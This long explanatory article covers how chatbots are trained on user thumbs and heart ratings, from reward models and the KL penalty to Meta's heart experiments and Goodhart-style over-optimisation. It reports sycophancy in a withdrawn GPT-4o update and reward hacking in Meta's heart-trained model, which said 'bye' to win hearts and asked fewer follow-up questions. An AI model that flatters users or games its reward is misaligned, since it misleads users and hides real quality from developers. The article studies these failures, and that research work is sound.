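# Training language models on user ratings: can thumbs-up and thumbs-down produce exceptional answers?

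## How ratings are turned into training

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Meta AI let users rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or on some services a heart. Companies can use these ratings to compare versions of a model and to train new ones. In its public post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI listed thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback among the signals it uses to train its models. This raises the question of whether training on millions of users' ratings could make every answer excellent.

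Training a model on user ratings to give superb answers is difficult for two reasons. A rating passes through several steps before it changes the model, and information is lost along the way. Also, "superb" can mean free of faults, popular, or outstanding, and a training signal that works well for one of these goals can work badly for another.

### The stages of training

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or word fragment), given the text so far, and writes by drawing one token after another. In its first training stage, pretraining, it learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The model gains most of its knowledge in this stage but does not learn the habit of answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages, gives the example of a model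 that has only been pretrained and continues "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?" instead of answering.

The next step is supervised fine-tuning, or training by imitation. Developers collect prompts with good answers, written by people or existing models, and train the model to predict those answers token by token. This teaches it the format and manner of an assistant. But each prompt has only one answer to copy, and the data doesn't indicate what would have been better or worse.

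Reinforcement learning supplies that missing information. The model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a number (the reward), and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring answers less likely. The score usually covers the whole answer. Researchers call the model at this stage the policy, a rule that assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. One practical reason for the method, Lambert notes, is that people and machines find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

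Training on user ratings nearly always means adding them to other rewards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a weighted mix of signals for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The choice of signals and their relative weights shapes the resulting model. An April 2025 update to GPT-4o added thumbs data to the mix, but OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter its users.

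According to Lambert, OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose methods ChatGPT inherited, using about 10,000 example answers for imitation, 33,000 prompts with pairs of answers for people to compare, and 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Developers now run many more rounds with far more data, and several train separate specialist models for different domains before merging their skills into one model, but the same three kinds of training are still recognisable.

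### One heart, from tap to update

Suppose a user asks Meta AI to draft a toast for her sister's wedding, likes the draft and presses the heart button. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes what Meta's engineers did with such reactions.

The team built its training examples from the chatbot's log. Each example held up to ten turns of the earlier conversation, the user's latest prompt, the model's answer, and a label of 1 if the answer received a heart or 0 if it did not. Only about one in every thousand of the chatbot's messages receives a heart, so almost all the zeros mean only that the user didn't react. An answer gets the same 0 whether the user loved it and closed the app or hated it. To give the training enough positive cases, the team assembled a million examples, 10% of which had hearts.

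They used these examples to train a reward model, which predicts how people would judge an answer. Theirs was a user-signal model because it learned from users' actions rather than the judgements of hired staff. Developers usually build a reward model by replacing a language model's last layer, which produces next-token probabilities, with a layer that outputs a single number. Meta used an 8-billion-parameter version of its Llama 3 model, and the output was an estimate $p$ of the probability that a given answer would receive a heart in a given conversation.

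The training minimises a quantity called binary cross-entropy. For one example with label $c$ (1 or 0), the loss is

$$L = -\big[\,c \log p + (1-c)\log(1-p)\,\big].$$

Only one of the two terms is ever active. If the reward model put the chance of a heart at 10% and the heart came, the loss is $-\log 0.1 \approx 2.30$. If no heart came, it is $-\log 0.9 \approx 0.11$. Confident mistakes cost a great deal and confident hits almost nothing, and the lowest average loss goes to a model whose predictions match the share of similar answers that really earned a heart. (Meta's sample contained a hundred times the natural share of hearts, so the raw figure overstates the true chance. This does no harm when the purpose is to rank one answer above another.)

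The last step trains the chatbot itself, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. For each prompt, taken from real traffic, the engineers had the chatbot write four answers, scored them with the reward model, and trained the chatbot on the highest-scoring one. They ran about 10,000 of these updates on 256 graphics processors over one or two days. Besides the heart model, they used two other reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, both trained on comparisons by hired annotators. Those two had weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the engineers varied the weight on hearts between 0 and 0.3.

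The heart reaction from the bride's sister affected the policy only indirectly. It slightly changed the reward model's estimate of what people like, and the model then used that estimate to score thousands of answers that no user had seen, to prompts that may have had nothing to do with weddings. Sparse ratings are usable only because the reward model generalises in this way, so that one reaction in a thousand messages can inform the scoring of the other 999. The policy therefore learns from the reward model's generalisations, right or wrong, and never from a user's opinion of the new answer. Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the labels. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which Lambert mentions, does this with single good-or-bad labels. These methods still have to generalise from rated answers to unrated ones.

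### Learning from comparisons

The older and more common source of reward is the paid rater, a person hired to judge answers under written guidelines. Paid raters mostly compare. They see two answers to the same prompt and choose one, and the training uses a different loss, named after the Bradley-Terry model of paired contests. The reward model gives each answer a score $r$, and the model of the rater's choice is

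$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Take two drafts of the toast with scores of 1.2 and 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and $\sigma(0.8) \approx 0.69$, so the reward model predicts that a rater will prefer the first draft 69% of the time. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the rater really chose:

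$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

If the rater picked the first draft, the loss is about 0.37, and training widens the gap between the scores a little. If she picked the second, the loss is about 1.17, and training moves the scores closer together or reverses their order.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same 69%, so a score has no fixed zero and no level at which an answer counts as good. Lambert points out that the preferred answer need not even be correct, because the rater may have been choosing the less bad of two failures. Similarly, picking the better of two brilliant answers produces the same kind of record as picking the better of two dull ones. A single rating does judge one answer on its own, but it also reflects the circumstances. A cheerful user in a friendly conversation may give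 a heart to almost any answer. A comparison holds the user, the question and the mood constant, so it isolates the differences between the two answers.

### How hard to push

With a reward model in hand, a developer could simply search for whatever answers score highest. Nobody does this without a restraint, because a reward model is reliable only for answers somewhat like those it learned from. The standard objective therefore has two terms:

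$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the expected reward, which is the average score of the answers that the policy writes. Maximising this term alone would move all the probability onto whatever the reward model scores highest. The second term is the KL penalty, which penalises the policy for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over answers that the policy writes. The divergence is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as the policy favours answers that the starting model would seldom have given. The number $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty, so a large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the starting model and a small one lets it move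 further away to increase the reward.

If a policy could solve this problem exactly, the result would be

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Training multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that depends on its score. If the starting model was equally likely to write either of the earlier drafts, which scored 1.2 and 0.4, then with $\beta = 0.8$ the better-scoring draft becomes $e^{1} \approx 2.7$ times as likely as the other. With $\beta = 0.1$ it becomes $e^{8}$, or about 3,000, times as likely, which all but eliminates the other draft.

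The formula implies that the penalty does not, in theory, rule out rare exceptional answers. If the starting model would write an exceptional answer a million times less often than an ordinary one, then with $\beta = 0.1$, a score about 1.4 points higher would make the two equally likely. But the reward model can give the exceptional answer that lead only if something in its training data separated outstanding answers from merely good ones. In practice, the policy must also write such an answer during training before any score can reinforce it.

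Best-of-N is the simplest illustration of the second condition. The procedure draws N answers from a model, scores them with a reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. When used to answer a user, it leaves the model unchanged and only requires extra computation. Lambert reports that related techniques often sit behind the "Pro" tiers of chat products. Developers can also train the model on the highest-scoring answers, as Meta did with N = 4. Other successful recipes have used 10 to 30 answers per prompt, or more. An answer in the top 1% of what a model can write will appear among four draws about 4% of the time and among thirty draws about 26% of the time, but it is kept only if the reward model gives it the highest score.

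### What a thumb leaves out

User ratings and paid comparisons also differ in how they are collected. A user rates an answer to her own question, in which she has a stake, and does so when she feels like it, without instructions or pay. The mix of subjects therefore depends on who chooses to react. Han and colleagues found that heart reactions are concentrated in companionable chat, recommendations and personal writing, and that people often leave one to end a conversation warmly. A paid rater judges whatever the company assigns, including prompts chosen because the model handles them badly, and follows long written instructions covering priorities and difficult cases. Lambert puts a small contract for comparison data at about half a million dollars, with weekly deliveries over six weeks, and expects the buyer to discard much of the early data.

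Unlike the paid rater, the user knows what she wanted and whether the toast sounds like her. But the rater has time to check a claim and has seen many other answers.

A single thumb also records very little. The user may have given the toast a heart because it was funny, kind or short, or because she was in a good mood, and the reward model has to infer the reason from correlations across many examples. The label applies to the whole text, so a strong opening and a weak ending receive the same credit. It also omits the strength of the reaction, so "That will do" and "this is the best speech I have ever read" both become 1. And because the user saw only one draft, her rating doesn't show whether she would have immediately preferred another.

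Paid comparisons include the alternative answer. Raters often also mark how strongly they prefer one answer, on a scale of five or eight steps, but developers usually reduce those steps to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. Meta included the size of the preference in the loss for Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3, once the benefit had shrunk. Both kinds of data therefore tend to lose the difference between good and extraordinary answers, except indirectly, when the better answer wins more often. Some companies occasionally show ordinary users two answers side by side and ask which they prefer, which gives developers an alternative to compare against but still not the user's reason.

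### Tasks with and without a test

When a program can check the answer, as with a sum or a piece of code with tests, developers can drop the reward model and give reward when the result is right. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming depends on it. A checker can have gaps, but it measures something close to the goal and applies the same standard to every answer.

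Lambert illustrates the contrast with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different chatbots. Informed people can argue about which is better, and may even come to agree, but they can't check the answer as they could check who the president of the United States is. The same holds for subjective qualities such as style, insight and originality. The reward model is then the only measure available during training, and a higher score means higher predicted approval. Whether the answer has also improved depends on how accurate the prediction is for kinds of answers that nobody has judged yet.

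Reinforcement learning was also developed on problems with steadier rewards, and its classical theory assumes that the same action in the same situation earns a fixed return. Human preferences change over time, differ between people, and depend on how the choice appears on screen. A reward model reduces all of this variation to one number.

Many real requests mix tasks that can be checked with tasks that require judgment. If a user wants a poem in which every sentence begins with the letter g, a short program can check the letters, but the poem may follow the rule and still be bad. Similarly, looking up the citations in a legal memo doesn't establish whether its argument is sound. Progress on the checkable part is therefore weak evidence of progress on the rest.

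### Three things "good" can mean

A faultless answer has no errors, follows every instruction and offends no one, but it may be forgettable. An answer has wide appeal if most users approve of it. An exceptional answer is one that knowledgeable judges would place among the best they have seen, and such answers are often risky in ways that some readers dislike.

In an invented example, a hundred users receive a warm, conventional wedding toast, and ninety press thumbs-up. Another hundred receive a toast built around one odd, closely observed story about the couple. Sixty-five press thumbs-up and the rest find it strange, but experienced speechwriters think it is the best they have read in years. Neither toast has a fault in the ordinary sense. A reward model that predicts these ratings correctly will score the first toast at 0.90 and the second at 0.65, and training will move the policy toward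 the first. The reward model is accurate, but it predicts how many people approve, which is the wrong quantity for a company that wants exceptional speeches. If ninety users had also approved of the odd toast, the scores would have tied, and the ratings would have given no reason to prefer the better toast.

People who disagree about user ratings often have different members of this trio in mind. Some favour learning from users' reactions, which they consider the most direct evidence of what serves people, and think companies should train on them in combination with other rewards. More cautious people would use ratings to find faults, since a thumbs-down usually marks something that went wrong, but would keep them out of the reward because a model pushed too far toward predicted approval eventually gets worse. Others would not use reactions as a standard of quality and would rely on written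 criteria (rubrics) and on experts' examples and judgements. These groups disagree about two questions of fact: whether users approve of the better answer when they see it, and whether training on preferences, whoever supplies them, can teach a model to produce exceptional work.

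## The case for learning from users' reactions

The first argument for training on users' reactions is that the users themselves judge the answers. Paid raters apply guidelines that researchers wrote, and Han and colleagues argue that a model trained on their ratings learns to serve the researchers' idea of what users want. They argue that the gap between that idea and what users actually want matters more as a chatbot's audience grows to include people with quite different goals. The woman who wanted a wedding toast knows her sister and which jokes the family will forgive. If she loves a draft that a rater following the guidelines would mark down for informality, supporters of user ratings would ask why the rater's judgment should count for more than hers.

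The other argument for learning from reactions is that users supply so much data. At one heart per thousand messages, the 100,000 hearts in Meta's training set imply a pool of about 100 million messages. Meta hired nobody to produce them, and the requests are ones people really bring to the chatbot, including whatever became popular last week.

More data can also make up for some of the information missing from a single reaction. Han and colleagues took a public set of paired comparisons, randomly removed one answer from each pair, and labelled the remaining answer 1 if it had won and 0 if it had lost. A reward model trained on these single labels was only about 3% less accurate at picking the winner in new pairs than one trained on the full pairs, and beyond 100,000 examples the gap became marginal. However, the labels still came from people who had seen both answers, so the experiment measured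 how much accuracy is lost by removing the pairing but didn't test the effect of users' passing moods.

To check that a heart reflects more than mood, the team looked at whether new users came back. Users who gave hearts to a share of answers ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. The analysis controlled for how much each person used the chatbot on the first day, but people who are fond of chatbots may still both leave hearts and return, whatever the quality of the answers.

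### Meta's live test of hearts

Before training anything on hearts, Han and colleagues tested whether their user-signal model could predict how often users would give them. They had ten versions of the chatbot, none trained to earn hearts, answer the same 10,000 prompts, and averaged the model's scores for each version. They then compared these averages with the results of Meta's tests of each version on live users. The correlation between predicted and real changes in how often users gave hearts was 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. A company could use such a model to block a release that users would like less, without using the scores in training.

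That correlation comes from models that weren't trained to raise the score. Training models to raise it is a harder test. Meta trained three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts, assigned users to them at random, and collected at least a million prompts for each.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million prompts | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
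| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% with the milder version and 28% with the strongest. The milder version earned about 97 extra hearts per million prompts (95% confidence interval 7 to 187), so its true gain could be close to zero. The strongest earned about 280 extra (187 to 374). Both intervals are somewhat too narrow because they treat every prompt as independent, although one person may send dozens. More than 998,000 of each million prompts received no heart, and the heart count can't show whether those answers got better or worse.

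The helpfulness score does cover ordinary requests, and it fell. Han and colleagues put the losses at about 4% for the milder version and 16% for the strongest, but percentages mean little for a score with no fixed zero. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the score gaps into preferences: hired annotators would prefer the baseline's answer to the milder version's about 52% of the time (a gap of 0.07), and to the strongest version's about 56% of the time (a gap of 0.25). By this estimate the loss is modest, but helpfulness is the measure that comes closest to general quality. Safety also fell. Users seldom give a heart to a refusal, so the user-signal model gave proper refusals low scores, and filtering the training data hardly helped.

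The "bye" figures are an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score through features that correlate with reward, without doing what the reward was meant to measure. People often leave a heart as they say goodbye, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to get one, so the policy learned to say goodbye. In one conversation, the user typed gibberish several times, and the strongest version wished him well and said goodbye each time. Both versions trained on hearts also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, presumably because a question keeps a conversation open. A model that stops asking what users mean is worse for those with vague requests, and hearts don't measure that decline.

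Han and colleagues suggest a fix that they did not try. In a weighted sum, a large gain in predicted hearts can offset a loss of helpfulness. They would instead count hearts only when the helpfulness score stays high, so that a goodbye earns reward only at the natural end of a conversation.

The answers behind the 28% gain were more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, but they were not longer. The biggest increases in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The user-signal model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and the team concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. The change in tone may be an improvement in companionship, since warmth is much of what people come for, but it gives no reason to expect a better legal memo or a toast that a speechwriter would admire.

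### Learning from what users write back

Users also reply to the chatbot, and their replies are far more common than hearts and contain much more information. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had a language model sort the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. In about 27% of the messages, users retried an earlier request and gave some feedback on the answer, such as "Could you provide more details?" Only 1.25% were praise. After the fifth turn of a conversation, 83% of user messages were retries of this kind.

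The researchers, most of them at Meta, turned these replies into training data in two ways. In the first, a model rewrote the original answer to address the user's complaint, and the two versions became a training pair, with the rewrite marked as better. The second method covered requests that got no follow-up. A model summarised the user's past conversations into a short description of her preferences (a "persona"), wrote 64 answers to her request, and had a reward model score them using that description. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became the pair.

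Both methods then train the policy by direct preference optimisation, which needs no reward model at the training step. It rests on the exact solution given earlier for reward with a KL penalty. Turned round, that solution expresses the reward of an answer as $\beta \log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. If one puts this into the Bradley-Terry loss, the constant cancels, and what remains is

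$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{+}\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{-}\mid x)}\right),$$

where $y^{+}$ is the better answer and $y^{-}$ the worse. The loss falls as the policy, compared with the starting model, shifts probability from the second to the first. Jin and colleagues also put the user's persona into the prompt, so that the model learns what suits this user and not only what suits people in general.

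The experiment started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A judge model with information about each user's history rated the untrained Llama model's answers above ChatGPT's original ones 32.5% of the time. After the Llama model was trained on rewrites guided by users' complaints, that figure rose to 52.0%. In a small human study, ten people judged fifty answers each and preferred the two trained models to the starting model 73% and 74% of the time.

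It is less clear how much of this gain came from the users. When the model rewrote the same answers from scratch, without seeing the complaint, training on the results brought the win rate to 46.3%. So about 14 of the 20 points required no feedback, and the complaints added about 6. On AlpacaEval, a standard test of instruction-following, the persona-based method reached 77.9%, against 77.0% for the same training with a reward model that had no information about the user. Filtering the data made an even larger difference. The researchers used conventional reward models to discard low-quality material and rewrites that looked no better than the original. The gain on the user-based test was 23.4 points with this filter and 2.5 without it.

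The same team reports that the average score on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8% after training on conversations in which a user points to a faulty step in a solution. The users were simulated, and their comments came from an existing dataset in which human annotators had marked every step of each solution as right or wrong. The experiment shows that a model can improve when told where it went wrong, even without the correct answer, but ordinary users would have to find the faulty step themselves.

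*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) relies on complaints alone. In its data, 12% of conversations contained dissatisfaction and 5% satisfaction. These labels are GPT-4's judgments, not users' clicks, and follow criteria GPT-4 had drawn from conversations with thumbs ratings. DRIFT pairs the answer that displeased the user with a fresh answer from the model in training, treats the fresh one as better, and repeats the process as the model changes. Nobody checks that the fresh answer is better. The method assumes that a current model, usually prompted with the complaint, will on average improve on a reply that a user objected to.

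The method produced modest gains. On WildBench, where a judge model scores answers to difficult requests from real users, a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 48.7 to 51.7 and a 14-billion-parameter one from 55.1 to 58.4. The smaller model's AlpacaEval win rate rose by 9 points, but by only 3 after a correction for the judge's bias toward long answers, and most of those 3 came from a brief warm-up on 491 pairs. Wang and colleagues also tried the reverse, treating the answers users liked as the standard and the model's own attempts as the worse ones. The smaller model's WildBench score fell to 42.9 after one round and 37.9 after two. The liked answers were a fixed set from older systems, and training a newer model toward them made it worse.

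That result suggests that complaints are more useful than praise for training, but it doesn't show that the complaints have to come from users. When the researchers replaced the answers users had rejected with ones GPT-4 had marked down, the larger model did slightly better than before, reaching 59.3, and the smaller one did slightly worse.

A third approach tries to assign credit to individual tokens, which a heart reaction cannot do. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses self-distillation, in which one model serves as both teacher and student. After the user replies to an answer, the model recomputes the probability of each token in that answer with the reply in its context. Training then moves the probabilities the model assigns without the reply toward these new ones. If the user writes that the boiling point is wrong, the tokens that gave the number should become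 less likely, while the rest of the answer should change little.

The design also offers some protection against irrelevant replies. In a demonstration with Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, follow-ups unrelated to the answer produced adjustments close to zero. But if the model tends to accept users' mistaken corrections, its judgment of the answer in hindsight will be wrong too.

Users' written conversations also suggest different preferences from their heart reactions. According to the personas that Jin and colleagues' model inferred for 5,000 WildChat users, 84.5% preferred a serious, formal tone and 4.9% a casual, humorous one. Training on hearts had pushed Meta's chatbot in the opposite direction. Neither result refutes the other, because the people who came to a research project for free access to ChatGPT are not the people who chat with Meta AI. A company that wants to learn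 from its users therefore still has to choose which users and which of their actions to count.

### Are users' complaints too noisy to learn from?

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) are the main sceptics. Their paper, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tested a 2024 proposal to find replies in which users praise or criticise an answer, then train models toward the praised answers and away from the criticised ones. Even before any training, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average and, in one of their two datasets, also of lower quality. When the researchers read the examples, they found people congratulating the chatbot for complying with requests it should have refused.

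Training on praise and criticism as bare labels, which is close to training on thumbs, gave mixed results. Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter model, barely changed its score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, and its WildBench score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 or 24.3, depending on the dataset. Mistral, another 7-billion-parameter model, mostly improved, but from very low scores. Some of the noise may have come from the language model the researchers used to detect feedback, rather than from users. On their carefully annotated conversations, it correctly classified only 55% of messages as praise, criticism or neither.

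They then tried using the content of the complaints. A stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrote the criticised answers, either using the complaint or from scratch, and the smaller models were trained to imitate the rewrites. With data from WildChat, Vicuna scored higher on MT-Bench when the rewrites used the complaints (6.86) than when they were written from scratch (6.38). On WildBench, using the complaints lowered scores from 28.0 to 23.4 for Vicuna and from 51.7 to 31.8 for Mistral.

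Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants, and that training on complaints instead teaches a model to guess at unspoken wishes. Suppose a user asks for a short toast, then changes her mind and asks for a longer one. Her complaint is sincere, but the first toast wasn't at fault, and training a model to give the longer toast in reply to her first request teaches it to ignore the word "short".

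Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, who made the 2024 proposal, reply in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) that the feedback works and the problem is how it was measured. In their first experiment, they took answers to 500 hard questions in fields such as mathematics and programming and had a model add errors to each answer in four ways. For instance, it deleted the condition from a database command so that the command would wipe every user instead of only the inactive ones. Two models then tried to improve the spoiled answers, with and without a short comment from a simulated user. The larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, repaired 86.3% of the errors without the comment and 95.6% with it. The smaller, Qwen3-8B, went from 49.2% to 80.8%.

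In a test on 1,000 complaints from real conversations, the larger model's revisions resolved the issue in 70% of cases when it wasn't shown the complaint and 89% when it was. For the smaller model, the figures were 26% and 53%. But when a judge model compared the larger model's two revisions, it chose the one written without the complaint 55% of the time and the other 33%. In the 215 cases where only the revision written with the complaint resolved the issue, the judge chose that revision 34% of the time. Revisions written without the complaint changed the style more, and the judge seems to have favored better style over resolving the issue.

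This is a serious objection to one part of Liu and colleagues' evidence. They also used a reward model to compare the rewrites directly. The versions that used complaints won 19% of the time when the reward model was given only the original request, and 48% when it was given the complaint as well. A judge that misses repairs would produce figures like these. That flaw explains the training results less easily, because scores from the same judge showed a benefit on MT-Bench and a loss on WildBench. Jin and colleagues' filter may explain more of the disagreement, since they too got almost nothing from complaints until they screened the rewrites. They also found that imitation, which is how Liu and colleagues trained, did worse than learning from pairs.

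The reply has weaknesses, mostly in the real conversations. A model judged whether each revision had resolved the user's issue, and the researchers compared its judgments with a human annotator's. Agreement was good for planted errors, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), but kappa was only 0.24 for real complaints, based on just 63 examples. The test is also somewhat circular, because a revision written in response to a complaint has an obvious advantage when judged on whether it addresses that complaint. Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe this measure as an approximation. The 89% and 70% therefore deserve less confidence than the results for planted errors, where the fault is known.

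The researchers dropped praise, then had a model remove any complaint that reflected one user's taste or situation, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan or a remark about tone. The remaining 47.9% of complaints concerned errors and omissions that would trouble any reader. The method worked less well for creative writing. When they checked the spoiled answers by hand, 92% of those in the technical categories were worse, but only 59% of the creative ones were, because reversing a detail in a story often leaves a good story. The researchers revised individual answers but did not train a model, although they expect the benefit to carry over to training.

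Their most useful result for thumbs ratings comes from varying how much the simulated user said. A comment that explained the fix raised the share of repaired errors by 9.3 points for the larger model and 31.6 for the smaller. Naming the problem without the fix raised it by about 6 and 17 points. A bare "this is wrong", the nearest thing to a thumbs-down, raised it by 3.4 and 10.3 points, about a third of the gain from explaining the fix. For errors that reversed cause and effect, the bare objection lowered the larger model's repair rate by about 5 points compared with no comment. A thumbs-down therefore carries some information, but it leaves out most of what the user knew.

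Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that models were worse at recognising a repair when they could not have made it unaided. The researchers speculate that users therefore supply knowledge the model lacks, which self-criticism or copying between models could not replace. If they are right, this may be the best argument for keeping users in the process. However, users' knowledge of errors is only weak evidence that they would recognise an unusually good answer.

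### Accepted and rejected code

Learning from reactions looks most straightforward in code completion. Cursor's code editor has a Tab feature that proposes the programmer's next edit, which she accepts by pressing the Tab key. According to C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning*, the feature runs whenever someone types a character or moves the cursor, more than 400 million times a day. Most of the difficulty is in deciding when not to suggest an edit.

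An older solution was to filter suggestions. According to Cursor, its rival GitHub Copilot used a small statistical model to compute a score from eleven inputs, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the last suggestion, and showed nothing if the score fell below 15%. Cursor wanted the main model to stop producing bad suggestions, so it chose policy gradient methods, a family of reinforcement learning algorithms. It released new versions frequently, collected acceptances and rejections of each version's suggestions, and trained again.

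A simple scoring rule can train such a model to make suggestions selectively. Suppose an accepted suggestion earns 3 points, a rejected one loses 1 point, and making no suggestion earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing the suggestion earns $3p - (1-p) = 4p - 1$ points on average, which is positive only when $p$ is above 25%. A model trained on this reward will learn to propose an edit when it estimates that $p$ is above that threshold, and otherwise to do nothing. A chatbot doesn't have this option because it has to answer every message.

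Cursor reports that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher accept rate. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$). The improvement was almost entirely a reduction in unwanted suggestions that interrupted them. Having fewer such faults is worthwhile for people who write code all day.

For several reasons, acceptance of a code suggestion is an easier signal to learn from than approval of prose. Almost every suggestion gets a verdict, whereas only one message in a thousand gets a heart. In an open-source imitation of the system, RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* counts a press of the Tab key as acceptance, and ten seconds without one, or a different edit, as rejection. Because verdicts are so common, the policy can be trained on them directly, without a reward model whose mistakes it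 could exploit. Each suggestion is short, so it is fairly clear what the programmer was judging. Unlike putting a heart on a wedding toast, accepting code also has consequences for the user, because the code goes into her program, where it may fail within minutes.

Even so, pressing Tab mainly shows that the suggestion matched what the programmer already meant to do. She may accept code with a security hole she hasn't noticed. She might well reject a much better four-line solution if it appeared while she was typing line twelve of a planned forty.

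## The case for using ratings to find faults, not as a target

A more cautious view accepts that users' reactions carry information and objects only to rewarding a model for them. A thumbs-down is good evidence that an answer failed somebody, so a company should look at the conversation, find the cause and fix it. But if the company rewards a model for getting thumbs-up, the model learns whatever tends to accompany them, and much of that has little to do with the answer. Liu and colleagues had mixed results when they tried to train on complaints, but still found the complaints informative about when and why users are dissatisfied.

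Ratings suit fault-finding because even an unusual complaint can reveal a fault. Suppose an engineer reads a hundred conversations that ended in a thumbs-down. She can discard forty where the user was merely cross, and the other sixty may still lead her to real bugs. In training, all hundred ratings affect the reward unless someone filters them first. A model can do some of this filtering. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used one to remove matters of taste, and a human annotator who reviewed 165 of its decisions judged 86% correct.

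Complaints also help most where automated checks are weakest. In the same researchers' test with planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash picked a repaired answer over an unrepaired one 87.7% of the time when it could fix the error without help, but 72.2% of the time when it had needed a user's comment to fix it. A company that uses one model to inspect another's answers will therefore tend to miss the faults that the inspecting model couldn't have repaired without help.

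### Goodhart's law and over-optimisation

The objection to using ratings as a target is a case of Goodhart's law, now usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to break down once a government relies on them for control. School tests, for example, indicate what pupils know fairly well under ordinary teaching, but less well once teachers teach to the test.

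Over-optimisation happens when training keeps raising a reward model's score after the quality of the answers has stopped improving. Suppose users give more thumbs-up to wedding toasts that mention guests by name, because those toasts are usually more personal. A reward model trained on these ratings scores toasts with names higher. At first, training the policy against this reward model makes its toasts more personal, so both the score and the quality rise. With more training, the policy adds names because they score well, and the quality stops rising. Eventually it writes a toast that lists every guest. This toast scores higher than anything in the training data, but nobody would want to hear it.

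Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this happens. They needed to measure true quality throughout training to see it fall, but human judgements would have cost too much. Instead of people, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimised a policy against the small models and tracked how the gold model scored the results.

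They found that the gain in true reward, $R$, depends on how far the policy has moved from the starting model. They measured that distance as $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-N and for reinforcement learning, the curves that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The coefficient $a$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $b$ sets how fast the reward model's errors offset that improvement. Both coefficients differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model.

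With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.1$, values chosen only for illustration, the best-of-N formula gives a gain of 0.9 at $d = 1$ and 2.1 at $d = 3$. The gain peaks at 2.5 when $d = a/2b = 5$, then falls to 1.6 at $d = 8$ and to zero at $d = 10$, where the policy is no better than before training. The reward model's own score keeps rising roughly in proportion to $d$, so a developer who watched only that score would see steady progress.

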